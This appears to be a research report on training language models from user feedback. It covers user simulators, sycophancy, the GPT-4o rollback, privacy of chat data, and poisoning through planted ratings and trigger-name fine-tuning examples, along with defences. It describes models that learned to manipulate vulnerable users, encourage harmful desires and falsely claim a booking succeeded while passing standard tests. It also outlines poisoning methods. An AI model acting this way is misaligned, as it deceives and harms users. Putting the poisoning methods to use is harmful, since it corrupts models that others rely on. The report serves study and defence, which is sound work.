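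According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators trained on logs sound natural but are extremely poor at sticking to the task they are given. The paper proposes further reinforcement learning that rewards both qualities.

### Google's simulators with intrinsic feedback

In these experiments the simulator supplied only the conversation, and separate judges still had to score the assistant. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators at Google that do both. Before each new message, the simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last response, with five parts:

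- a first-person thought about the response;
- whether the assistant followed the instruction (yes, no or partially);
- a rating from 1 to 5;
- a reaction (critique, praise or neutral);
- a summary of any critique or praise in two to five words.

Logs contain no such evaluations, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them. For each WildChat response that the user replied to, it read the conversation through that reply and wrote what the user had probably thought of the response. This produced 238,636 evaluations, of which 14% were critiques and just over 1% praise. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models as simulators that generate both the evaluation and the user's next message from the earlier conversation alone.

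For draft A, the evaluation might contain the thought "This is far too long, and why am I apologising?", a rating of 2 and the summary "Too long, apologetic". As with WildReward, draft B would go unused, because no message follows it.

The ratings can differ from what the user said. In one of the examples the researchers gave Gemini, a user asks for a script that uses a tool called awk, gets one that uses grep, and replies, "ok that works", before asking how to run it every night. The sample answer rates the response only 3 out of 5 because it doesn't use awk. Such a user might agree with that rating, but it is a guess.

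Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with human ratings of 909 conversations, which people had given after working with an assistant on mathematics or documents. The simulators' average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for untrained models of the same sizes. The improvement was not statistically significant for the largest model. The simulators were also less critical than real users. On held-out WildChat conversations, they criticised the assistant in only 55% to 60% of the places where a user had.

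The researchers then used simulators with 4 billion weights to train a 1.5-billion-weight assistant with GRPO. The reward was the average rating over a three-turn conversation, given by either the simulator itself or a separate judge with 14 billion weights. The last column gives the share of checklist requirements the assistant met on WildBench. That share was 28.8% before training.

| Simulator | Source of reward | Computing for reinforcement learning (10¹⁹ operations) | Requirements met |
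|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | separate judge | 5.26 | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | simulator | 2.10 | 40.5% |
| Trained on messages only | separate judge | 5.29 | 40.6% |
| Trained with hidden evaluations | separate judge | 5.48 | 41.1% |
| Trained with hidden evaluations | simulator | 2.45 | 41.4% |

The new simulator's own ratings worked as well as the separate judge's and cut computing by 55%. The role-playing simulator's ratings also matched the judge's, with even less computing, so the saving came from removing the large judge. Learning the evaluations from logs added at most about a point. The computing figures leave out producing the evaluations and training the simulator. No real users tried these assistants, and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the evaluations and judged the final test.

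### How faithful the simulators are

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely a simulator can reproduce a particular person. A model reads a real conversation and describes the user's task and behaviour. A simulator uses the description to talk to an assistant as that user, and a judge rates the simulated user's similarity to the real one from 1 to 10.

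Across 700 conversations, descriptions by Qwen3.5-4B led to an average score of 3.41, and those by the much stronger GPT-5.5 led to 3.90. After the researchers trained the small model on descriptions it had revised after seeing where the simulations went wrong, its score rose to 4.95. The trained model's descriptions were more concrete. For example, it might write that a person adds requirements one at a time, as the tenant did, instead of calling them "goal-oriented".

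Even 4.95 is only around the middle of the scale, and the simulator had a description drawn from the conversation it was trying to reproduce. For a new task, a description drawn from the same person's other conversation was only modestly better than one drawn from a stranger's. A developer can therefore use these simulators to practise with plausible users, but not yet to predict what a particular tenant will think of an email. These limits make Cursor's preference for real users over simulated ones easier to understand.

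Even a perfectly faithful simulator would miss the errors its users miss. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to base the hidden thoughts only on what a normal person could check at a glance, such as format, length and whether the response answered every part of the request. If draft B had confidently misstated the landlord's legal duties, the simulated tenant could have given it a 5 anyway.

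## When user approval and user benefit differ

A real tenant could make the same mistake about draft B. They might click thumbs-up after reading it and learn of the legal error only when the landlord writes back, after the rating has been logged.

The general argument against training on approval is that a rating records how good an answer seemed at the time, and training makes a model produce more of whatever gets good ratings. If flattery, false confidence or emotional pull gets good ratings, training can make a model more popular but less useful. The best-studied result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

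### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between early and late ratings in a shopping task. Each of 200 people had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy a product and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

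Half the participants used a model trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome. Utility in the table is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

| Model trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | Regret rate | Average utility |
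|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

A company with only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second model. In one of the researchers' examples, a model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of three products had 8K resolution when none did.

A language model supplied the training ratings, so the study doesn't show how much training on real customers' ratings would increase such claims. The task also hid what the customer needed to check, whereas someone who asks for a shorter email can see at once whether it is shorter.

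In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension that asked people to rate a chat after it ended and again when they opened an email that seemed related. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of those. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently emailing colleagues about a workplace policy, and a colleague replied that the policy no longer existed.

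Trust was the only one of five qualities to change significantly, and the evidence is weak (p = 0.045, eight participants). One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical, so the study itself may have caused some of the decline in trust.

### What earns a good rating

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and they trusted the sycophantic model more. The effect was the same size whether participants read about hypothetical situations or talked to the model themselves.

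*Who's in Charge?* looked for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated. A model flagged conversations that might lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

When a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, the ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the model wrote for them, gave much lower ones, often because they already regretted it. A rating can therefore reflect harm the user has noticed, but it probably misses regret that comes the next day, after the user has closed the chat.

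These ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. People who ask a chatbot to make their romantic decisions for them may simply be more likely to approve of what it writes. The severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary traffic, the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Approval also depends on more ordinary things than flattery. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the most weight in people's ratings, although the survey of their priorities hadn't included it. Chen and colleagues found that long waits discouraged visitors to compar:IA from asking another question but had no visible effect on their votes.

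### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Suppose the tenant asks, "The heating is broken, so I can stop paying rent, right?", and the answer where they live is no. The reference model agrees with the tenant 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how reinforcement learning changes that share. In the notation used for the RLHF objective, the change is

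p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where *p* is the reference model's chance of agreeing, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its corrections, and Z = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections have another, these are the new shares of agreeing answers:

| Score for agreeing, relative to correcting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
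|---|---|---|
| 0.1 higher | 40% | 65% |
| 0.1 lower | 8% | 3% |

The same training can reduce sycophancy or worsen it, depending on which answer the reward model favours. If the reference model almost never agrees with the false claim, training has little sycophancy to amplify. When scores vary among the agreeing answers and among the corrections, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can lead training to increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average, especially when β is small.

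Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common, while on the rest it made sycophancy less common.

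Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. A tenant might reward the answer they hoped for, while an annotator who knows housing law might reward the correction. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture, but if it is right, the bias would be a particular problem for thumbs ratings, which nearly always come from the person who asked.

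### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

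Before the release, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But those tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly reflect the same approval that the new reward encouraged, so a model that had learned to please people would probably pass them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because its metrics were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

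By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The fuller account that followed promised changes to the release process:

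- a sycophancy evaluation before release;
- the power to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good;
- more weight for hands-on testing, and an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI said only that each may have contributed to the shift, which user feedback likely amplified. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* more firmly blames heavier weights for user satisfaction. That is plausible, but neither of OpenAI's statements reports training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would have isolated the reward's effect.

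A later case shows that a model can become more popular and more sycophantic at the same time. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the model won 64.78% of blind comparisons with the previous production model on live traffic. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that it went along with a wrong answer suggested by the user 19% or 23% of the time, depending on whether it reasoned before answering, compared with 7% for Grok 4. This happened even though xAI had trained Grok 4.1 specifically to be less sycophantic. During training, xAI used other AI models to judge style and personality. It also used human feedback but doesn't say whether any of it came from users' ratings, so the cause of the rise can't be determined from this case.

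### Sycophancy before preference training

Three language models tested in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) showed most of their sycophancy before preference training, although models are usually said to learn it from people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three sycophancy benchmarks on SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, using the copies their developers have released from each stage of training. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the model after supervised fine-tuning already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

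Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two behaviours in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The first is giving weight to a wrong answer that the user suggests while asking the question. Every pre-trained model they tested already did this, and did it more when the suggestion came from a professor. The second is giving up a correct answer when the user objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pre-trained models mostly kept their answer, while every post-trained model, including those with only supervised fine-tuning, gave it up more often.

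The two studies had different results for pre-trained models in conversation. Yang and colleagues found that pre-trained models abandoned correct answers more often than their fine-tuned versions did. The results may differ because of the objections used, since those in Yang and colleagues' study included arguments and citations written by GPT-5.5.

Neither study rules out thumbs ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the open models learned from prepared datasets. Olmo 3's preference training, for example, relied on contrasts between stronger and weaker models' answers, which do little to reward pleasing a particular user. But the results mean that a developer who ignored user ratings altogether would still have to deal with a sycophantic model.

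### Training on users who can be manipulated

An alarming experiment predates the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly had Llama 3 8B talk to simulated users in four settings, collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained the model on those ratings with KTO.

| Setting | What the user wanted | What the model learned |
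|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | to encourage it |
| Booking | a ticket, though the booking tool always failed | to claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice | help deciding whether to try something harmful | to leave out the risks |
| Politics | an answer to a loaded question | to agree with even extreme views |

The model started with safety training and behaved well in most settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

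In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users responsive to manipulation and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart using the users' background descriptions. It encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful desires and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

The attempted fixes worked poorly. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, barely reduced harm in the therapy setting but improved benchmark scores. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

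Language models played all the users, with prompts that made them reward the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, only that a simple method can find and exploit a small group who do, without anyone intending it.

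### What users' ratings are good for

Annotators aren't neutral either. Earlier research cited by Shapira and colleagues found that they favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test used 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that take over a user's judgement. Using the model to choose the best of up to 32 answers did not much change how often such responses appeared. That is better than favouring them, as raw thumbs ratings might, but it doesn't protect users from them.

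Annotators can also agree with each other and still misjudge the user's experience. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) studied an assistant for cooking and home repairs. Three annotators read the conversations and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with the users' own. Noise in the users' ratings probably explains some of that gap, but those ratings weren't arbitrary, since users who completed their task gave the highest scores.

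Even after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said thumbs data was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped expose the bad update within days. It probably works better as a warning for people to investigate than as a reward that training maximises automatically. A thumbs-down still needs checking, because a tenant may also give one to a correct answer that they must keep paying rent.

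### Delayed ratings and long-term outcomes

Liang and colleagues address the problem of early ratings by using a language model to simulate what happens after the user decides. The rater sees this simulated outcome before judging the conversation. Raising false hopes then doesn't improve the assistant's rating, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user.

This was easy in a shop with a complete list of product features. For the landlord email, the simulator would have to predict how a particular landlord would respond, and a wrong prediction could lead to rewarding the wrong draft. Asking the real tenant a week later avoids the need to predict, but many people won't answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues got second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations, even though they were paying the participants, and their software had to monitor email to determine when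 to ask. They didn't train a model on the results.

Long-term outcomes are even harder to turn into a reward. A company can easily measure whether people come back, but they may come back because they have become dependent on the product. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week study that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. If a dedicated study can't establish whether heavier use made people worse off, a developer has little hope of tracing someone's wellbeing to a single response. Randomised comparisons of whole model versions are more realistic, provided they measure something besides use and satisfaction.

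### Limiting the reward for approval

The simplest precaution is to give user approval little weight. In Meta's test with hearts, the lower weight reduced helpfulness less, but the model still learned to say goodbye too often.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted fix. When the user's belief is false, training subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with it. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if the reward already favours answers that correct the user. In the rent example with β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.1 brings agreement back from 40% to 20%. Relative rewards stay the same among the answers that agree and among those that don't, so the model can still learn to be clearer or more polite.

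The researchers proved that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. Earlier work reduced sycophancy by applying a similar penalty when choosing the best of several answers. In practice, software must detect that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, and a model could learn to agree in ways the software doesn't detect. The penalty also doesn't reduce the original 20%. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is present before preference training, developers need to correct the earlier data as well.

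### Sycophancy tests before release

A release test needs to measure how strongly a user's claim influences the model, which is different from how often the model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two using log-odds. Suppose a wrong suggestion shifts the log-odds of two models by 2 towards the wrong answer. A model that initially favoured the right answer by 3 keeps it, and one that favoured it by 1 switches. A test of easy questions would pass the first model, although it is just as easily influenced and would switch on harder questions.

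Testing also achieves little unless a bad result can stop the release. xAI measured the rise in Grok 4.1's sycophancy and released the model anyway. OpenAI made a stronger commitment by promising to let such results block a release. It also promised to act on testers' concerns that no metric captures, which is important because those concerns were the main warning before the GPT-4o update.

Averages can hide the worst cases. If an update pleases 98% of users slightly more and manipulates the other 2% into approving of harmful advice, every approval metric in the A/B test improves. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations of the kind the model was trained on. To find the harmful behavior in their therapy model, a tester would have had to write as one of the vulnerable users.

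## Personal data, consent and false feedback

The landlord record can teach a model about tone, but it also contains personal data. To be useful, the email has to name the landlord, give the tenant's address and describe a dispute between them. If the company trains on the conversation, strangers who use the next model might be able to extract some of these details. The tenant may have agreed to the training in a settings menu, but the landlord did not.

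### How users' text gets into the weights

The privacy risk depends on how a method uses the text. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in draft B, including the landlord's name. The tenant's messages are safer because developers usually leave them out of the loss, but the draft repeats many details from them. DPO and KTO also train directly on the text of a response.

With a reward model, the policy never trains on the logged drafts. It generates new responses and receives a score for each, so it could learn the landlord's name only by generating it and scoring higher as a result. This is more likely if the tenant's request contains the name, because the policy may copy it into a response that the update then reinforces.

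Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) measured the difference at Google in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, using models that are small by current standards. They had a larger model write 6,554 Python programs and inserted made-up file paths containing people's names into some of them. They counted a line as memorised if the trained model, given the surrounding code, filled it in almost exactly and a model that hadn't trained on these programs did not.

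| Use of the programs | Model | Lines memorised | File paths with names reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Training directly on preferences | Gemma 2B and 7B | 18.2% and 19.5% | 0.6% |

The method in the last row, IPO, is closely related to DPO. Pappu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with a reward model is safer for sensitive data than direct preference training. The first column of results supports this conclusion, though the models differed. The file paths are the closest thing in the experiment to a landlord's name, but the results for them hardly support the conclusion, because IPO almost never reproduced them either.

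Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what a model had memorised during supervised fine-tuning. Of 319 lines memorised during fine-tuning, 43% to 47% were still memorised after reinforcement learning on other data. The same model reproduced file paths 54.8% of the time before reinforcement learning. This rate didn't change with a strong KL penalty, but fell to 12.6% with the weakest one. That is expected, because the penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, which had memorised the paths. After 70 passes through the prompts used for reinforcement learning, the model had memorised fewer than 0.5% of them.

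### Detecting whether a conversation was in the training data

A model can also reveal information without reproducing any text. If the landlord has a copy of the email and can show that a model was trained on it, the landlord learns that the tenant discussed the dispute with a chatbot.

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested how well 13 methods detect whether an example was used in training, under realistic conditions. They post-trained Olmo 3 7B on 2.15 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, 260,000 preference pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, and held back similar examples for comparison. They measured AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training example above a random held-out one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method averaged 0.558, scoring about 0.66 on the fine-tuning data, 0.52 on the DPO data and 0.50 on the reinforcement learning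 data.

It is harder to detect whether a particular example was used in training when the training set is large. One detection method's AUC fell from 0.927 when the model trained on 20,000 examples to 0.517, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, when it trained on a million. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on its own customers' conversations therefore probably exposes each customer more than a large developer exposes each of its users.

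These results are averages over ordinary examples, so they understate the risk to a detail that appears in many conversations rather than just one. (Each of Pappu and colleagues' file paths appeared in about 15 programs.) Because detection is poor, a user who has turned training off also can't check from outside whether the company complied.

### Removing identifiers and limiting each person's influence

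Companies usually begin by separating conversations from accounts and filtering the text. Anthropic, for example, promises in *Is my data used for model training?* to separate feedback from the user's ID before using it. But a tenant's email in the conversation may still end with the tenant's name. Filters can replace names, phone numbers and addresses, but a neighbour could still recognise the flat from a broken boiler, a date and a street. A filter strict enough to remove every such clue would leave little of the email for a model to learn from.

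Differential privacy doesn't depend on spotting sensitive words. It limits how much anyone's data can change the result of training, whatever the data contain. The per-user version compares training with all of one user's conversations and training with none of them, and requires for every possible outcome that

P(outcome with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without them) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If a model trained without the tenant's conversations had a 1% chance of revealing their address, including them in training could raise that chance to at most 1.65% with ε = 0.5 and δ close to zero.

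The standard way to do this is to calculate the change to the weights that each user's data would cause, shrink any change above a fixed size, add the changes together and add random noise. The limit needs to apply to each user rather than each conversation, because if ε is 0.5 for one conversation, the factor for someone with 200 conversations can reach e^100, which offers no protection.

Even the per-user guarantee gives weaker protection to a person whom several users write about. If ten tenants write about the same landlord, the factor for the landlord can reach e^5, or about 148. The noise and the size limit also make it harder to learn from a rare complaint, even when the complaint is correct.

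### Why deletion doesn't reach the model

If the tenant deletes the conversation, the company can erase the log. But each training update combined the effects of many conversations and spread the result over billions of weights, so there is no separate piece to remove. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that turning the setting off stops future use, but that the data remain in models already trained and in training that has already started.

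The exact way to remove a conversation's influence from a model is to go back to a copy saved before the model trained on it and repeat all later training without that conversation. Training the current model to make particular text less probable takes less computation. However, it is hard to prove that this has worked, because a detection method that scores near chance can't be used to check whether the removal succeeded.

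The conversation may also have influenced a reward model, a simulated user or a set of grading criteria, which can each shape later models. Fast retraining makes this problem worse. If a new version is released every five hours, a tenant who deletes the conversation after a day may be almost five versions too late. If each version also starts from the previous one's weights, later versions inherit the conversation's influence.

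### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may use

The main rules for personal accounts, given below as of late 2026, appear in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | if the user's setting allows it | by default, unless the user opts out | while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
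| Storage with training allowed | up to 5 years in training systems, without the user's identity | until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
| Storage with training off | until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | the same as above | 72 hours |
| Private mode that training excludes | incognito chats | temporary chats | temporary chats |
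| Storage after feedback | up to 5 years | no separate period stated | up to 3 years |

Opting out and deleting chats both have exceptions. Anthropic keeps chats flagged for safety review for up to two years and may use them to train the models that enforce its usage policy. OpenAI may train on sessions in a programme for sensitive security work even if the user has opted out. It may also keep a deleted chat if it had already separated the chat from the user's account. Deleting a Gemini chat doesn't delete the copy that a reviewer has read.

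Giving feedback can override a user's choice to keep chats out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may put the entire conversation into training even after the user has opted out. Google has a similar rule, and the feedback can include chats from the last 24 hours. A tenant who rates draft B on Gemini with "Keep activity" off might also send Google a medical question from the same morning. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation and may train on it, regardless of the user's setting for ordinary chats.

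The thumbs-up in the landlord record can give the company permission to use the request, the complaint, both drafts and everything they reveal about the landlord. Some users may press the button without realising this.

People disagree about whether Anthropic's policy on training with user data is opt-in or opt-out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented it as a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that Anthropic had previously trained only on the data of users who turned the setting on, whereas the new policy allowed training unless they turned it off. The default therefore determines whether Anthropic can train on the data of users who click through the notice without reading it.

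Business customers get different terms. Anthropic's consumer rules don't cover its commercial services, and OpenAI doesn't train on business or API data by default. This protects companies' secrets, but the feedback then comes disproportionately from people with personal accounts, who may not want the same things as people using the same model at work.

### European rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so it matters whether a trained model counts as anonymous. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. It said the authorities should judge each claim of anonymity individually.

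An EDPB presentation (2025) gives two conditions: it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data directly from the model, and very unlikely that anyone could obtain them by asking it questions. Tests like Pappu and colleagues' are relevant to the second condition. A model that fills in people's names half the time would have trouble meeting it. If a model never does so, that is at least some evidence that it meets the condition.

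A company also needs a legal basis for the training. Consent is one, and Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* reports that the board accepts a company's legitimate interest as another. To rely on legitimate interest, the company must pass a three-step test: it has a legitimate interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Those people include the landlord, who has no setting to change because they have no account.

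Google relies on legitimate interest when it uses European users' chats to improve its models, and on consent for some features, such as training on voice recordings. Training by default can therefore be lawful in Europe, but the company must be able to justify it. Google also tells users that they may have a right to object.

### Planted ratings

Users who know that ratings change the model can also exploit the company by giving false ones to make the model repeat a lie or write insecure code. This might seem impractical, because attackers can only rate the model's answers, not write them, and honest users far outnumber them.

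Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a user can plant false statements in a model through feedback. Their attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, like any other user. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary preference data and trained Zephyr 7B, an open model, mostly with KTO. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples came from the attacker. After training, they asked the model to choose between a true statement and the planted one.

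| Planted content | Planted choice before | Planted choice after |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 5% | 51% to 65%, depending on the prompts |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% |

The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. In the news experiment, 100 were enough for a significant effect, and when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the planted ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities wouldn't reveal the attack.

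The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are what people normally ask. With up to 2,000 planted ratings, the model kept giving its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 planted ratings, half of the data, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 planted ratings. The researchers think it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to teach it a new claim.

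The effect was far smaller with DPO than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. With DPO, the planted claim about the animal appeared in about 11% of two-way choices and 5% of open answers. KTO's greater vulnerability is a problem for developers because it is the method designed for thumbs ratings. A reward model may offer more protection. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker had to corrupt a relatively large amount of a reward model's data to affect the final policy.

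These experiments used models with 7 billion weights, trained them directly on the ratings and took the honest feedback from a research dataset, so they don't show that 100 false ratings could change ChatGPT. A large company has far more data, filters it and combines it with other rewards. But it can't rely on the honest majority to outweigh a few hundred false ratings on a subject that hardly anyone else asks about.

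Clean data can even make planted data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied planted fine-tuning examples rather than planted ratings. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. These examples had no effect on their own. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others.

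The clean examples probably work by supplying a contrast. If every example has both the task and the name, the data doesn't link the hidden behaviour to the name in particular. The clean examples show that the name makes the difference. The effect extended beyond a harmless change of language. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating, paired with instructions that invited it. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under those instructions from 6.7% to 15.7%. Nobody has shown that ratings behave the same way, but a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

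### Defences

Hillel and colleagues tested their attack without defences, so the case for each of the following rests on indirect evidence.

Their finding that the number of planted ratings matters more than the proportion supports limiting ratings per account. If each account can contribute at most five ratings to a round of training, an attacker needs 20 accounts to plant 100. That would stop a lone prankster but not someone who can buy accounts in bulk. The limit probably wouldn't reduce quality much, since Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the same amount of data came from more users. Per-user differential privacy limits each user's influence more strictly, but it also weakens as the attacker adds accounts.

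A company that separates ratings from user IDs to protect privacy can no longer tell whether 100 ratings came from 100 people or from one. It has to apply its limit on ratings per user before it removes the IDs, or keep a random code for each account.

Another defence is to learn only from judgements on which independent users agree. This works for common requests, where thousands of other users outnumber an attacker. It fails for the fictional animal, because only the attackers ask about it, and they all agree. For rare subjects, the company would have to choose the judges itself, by showing the same answer to randomly selected users or to annotators. Requiring agreement would also exclude some honest complaints that only one user was in a position to make.

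Developers can screen for ratings that reward a bad answer, as the Qwen team does with its fairness check. Suppose a dataset has 100 planted ratings and 10,000 honest ones, and a screen catches 90% of the planted ratings but wrongly removes 2% of the honest ones. It would remove more honest ratings (200) than planted ones (90), but only ten planted ratings would remain, well below the 100 that had a significant effect.

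How often screening would catch false feedback in practice depends on the content. Security software can recognise many insecure patterns in code, but a false report about this morning's share prices is harder to check. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, removing harmful conversations before training sometimes led the model to subtler manipulation. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that developers should test the model after training it on the full mixture, as well as inspecting the suspicious examples.

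The last safeguard is to release each new version to a small share of users first. This can reveal broad changes, such as the fall in engagement with version 12 of Meta's chat characters, but it is poorly suited to detecting a narrow attack. If one request in a million concerns the planted subject, a trial with ten million requests will contain about ten of them, too few to noticeably change any average.

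A more useful test is to ask the old and new versions open questions about the subjects of the latest feedback, and have someone check any answer that has changed. That could catch a planted claim, though probably not a behaviour that depends on a trigger word the testers don't know. The company should also keep the previous version ready to restore, in case it has to withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.
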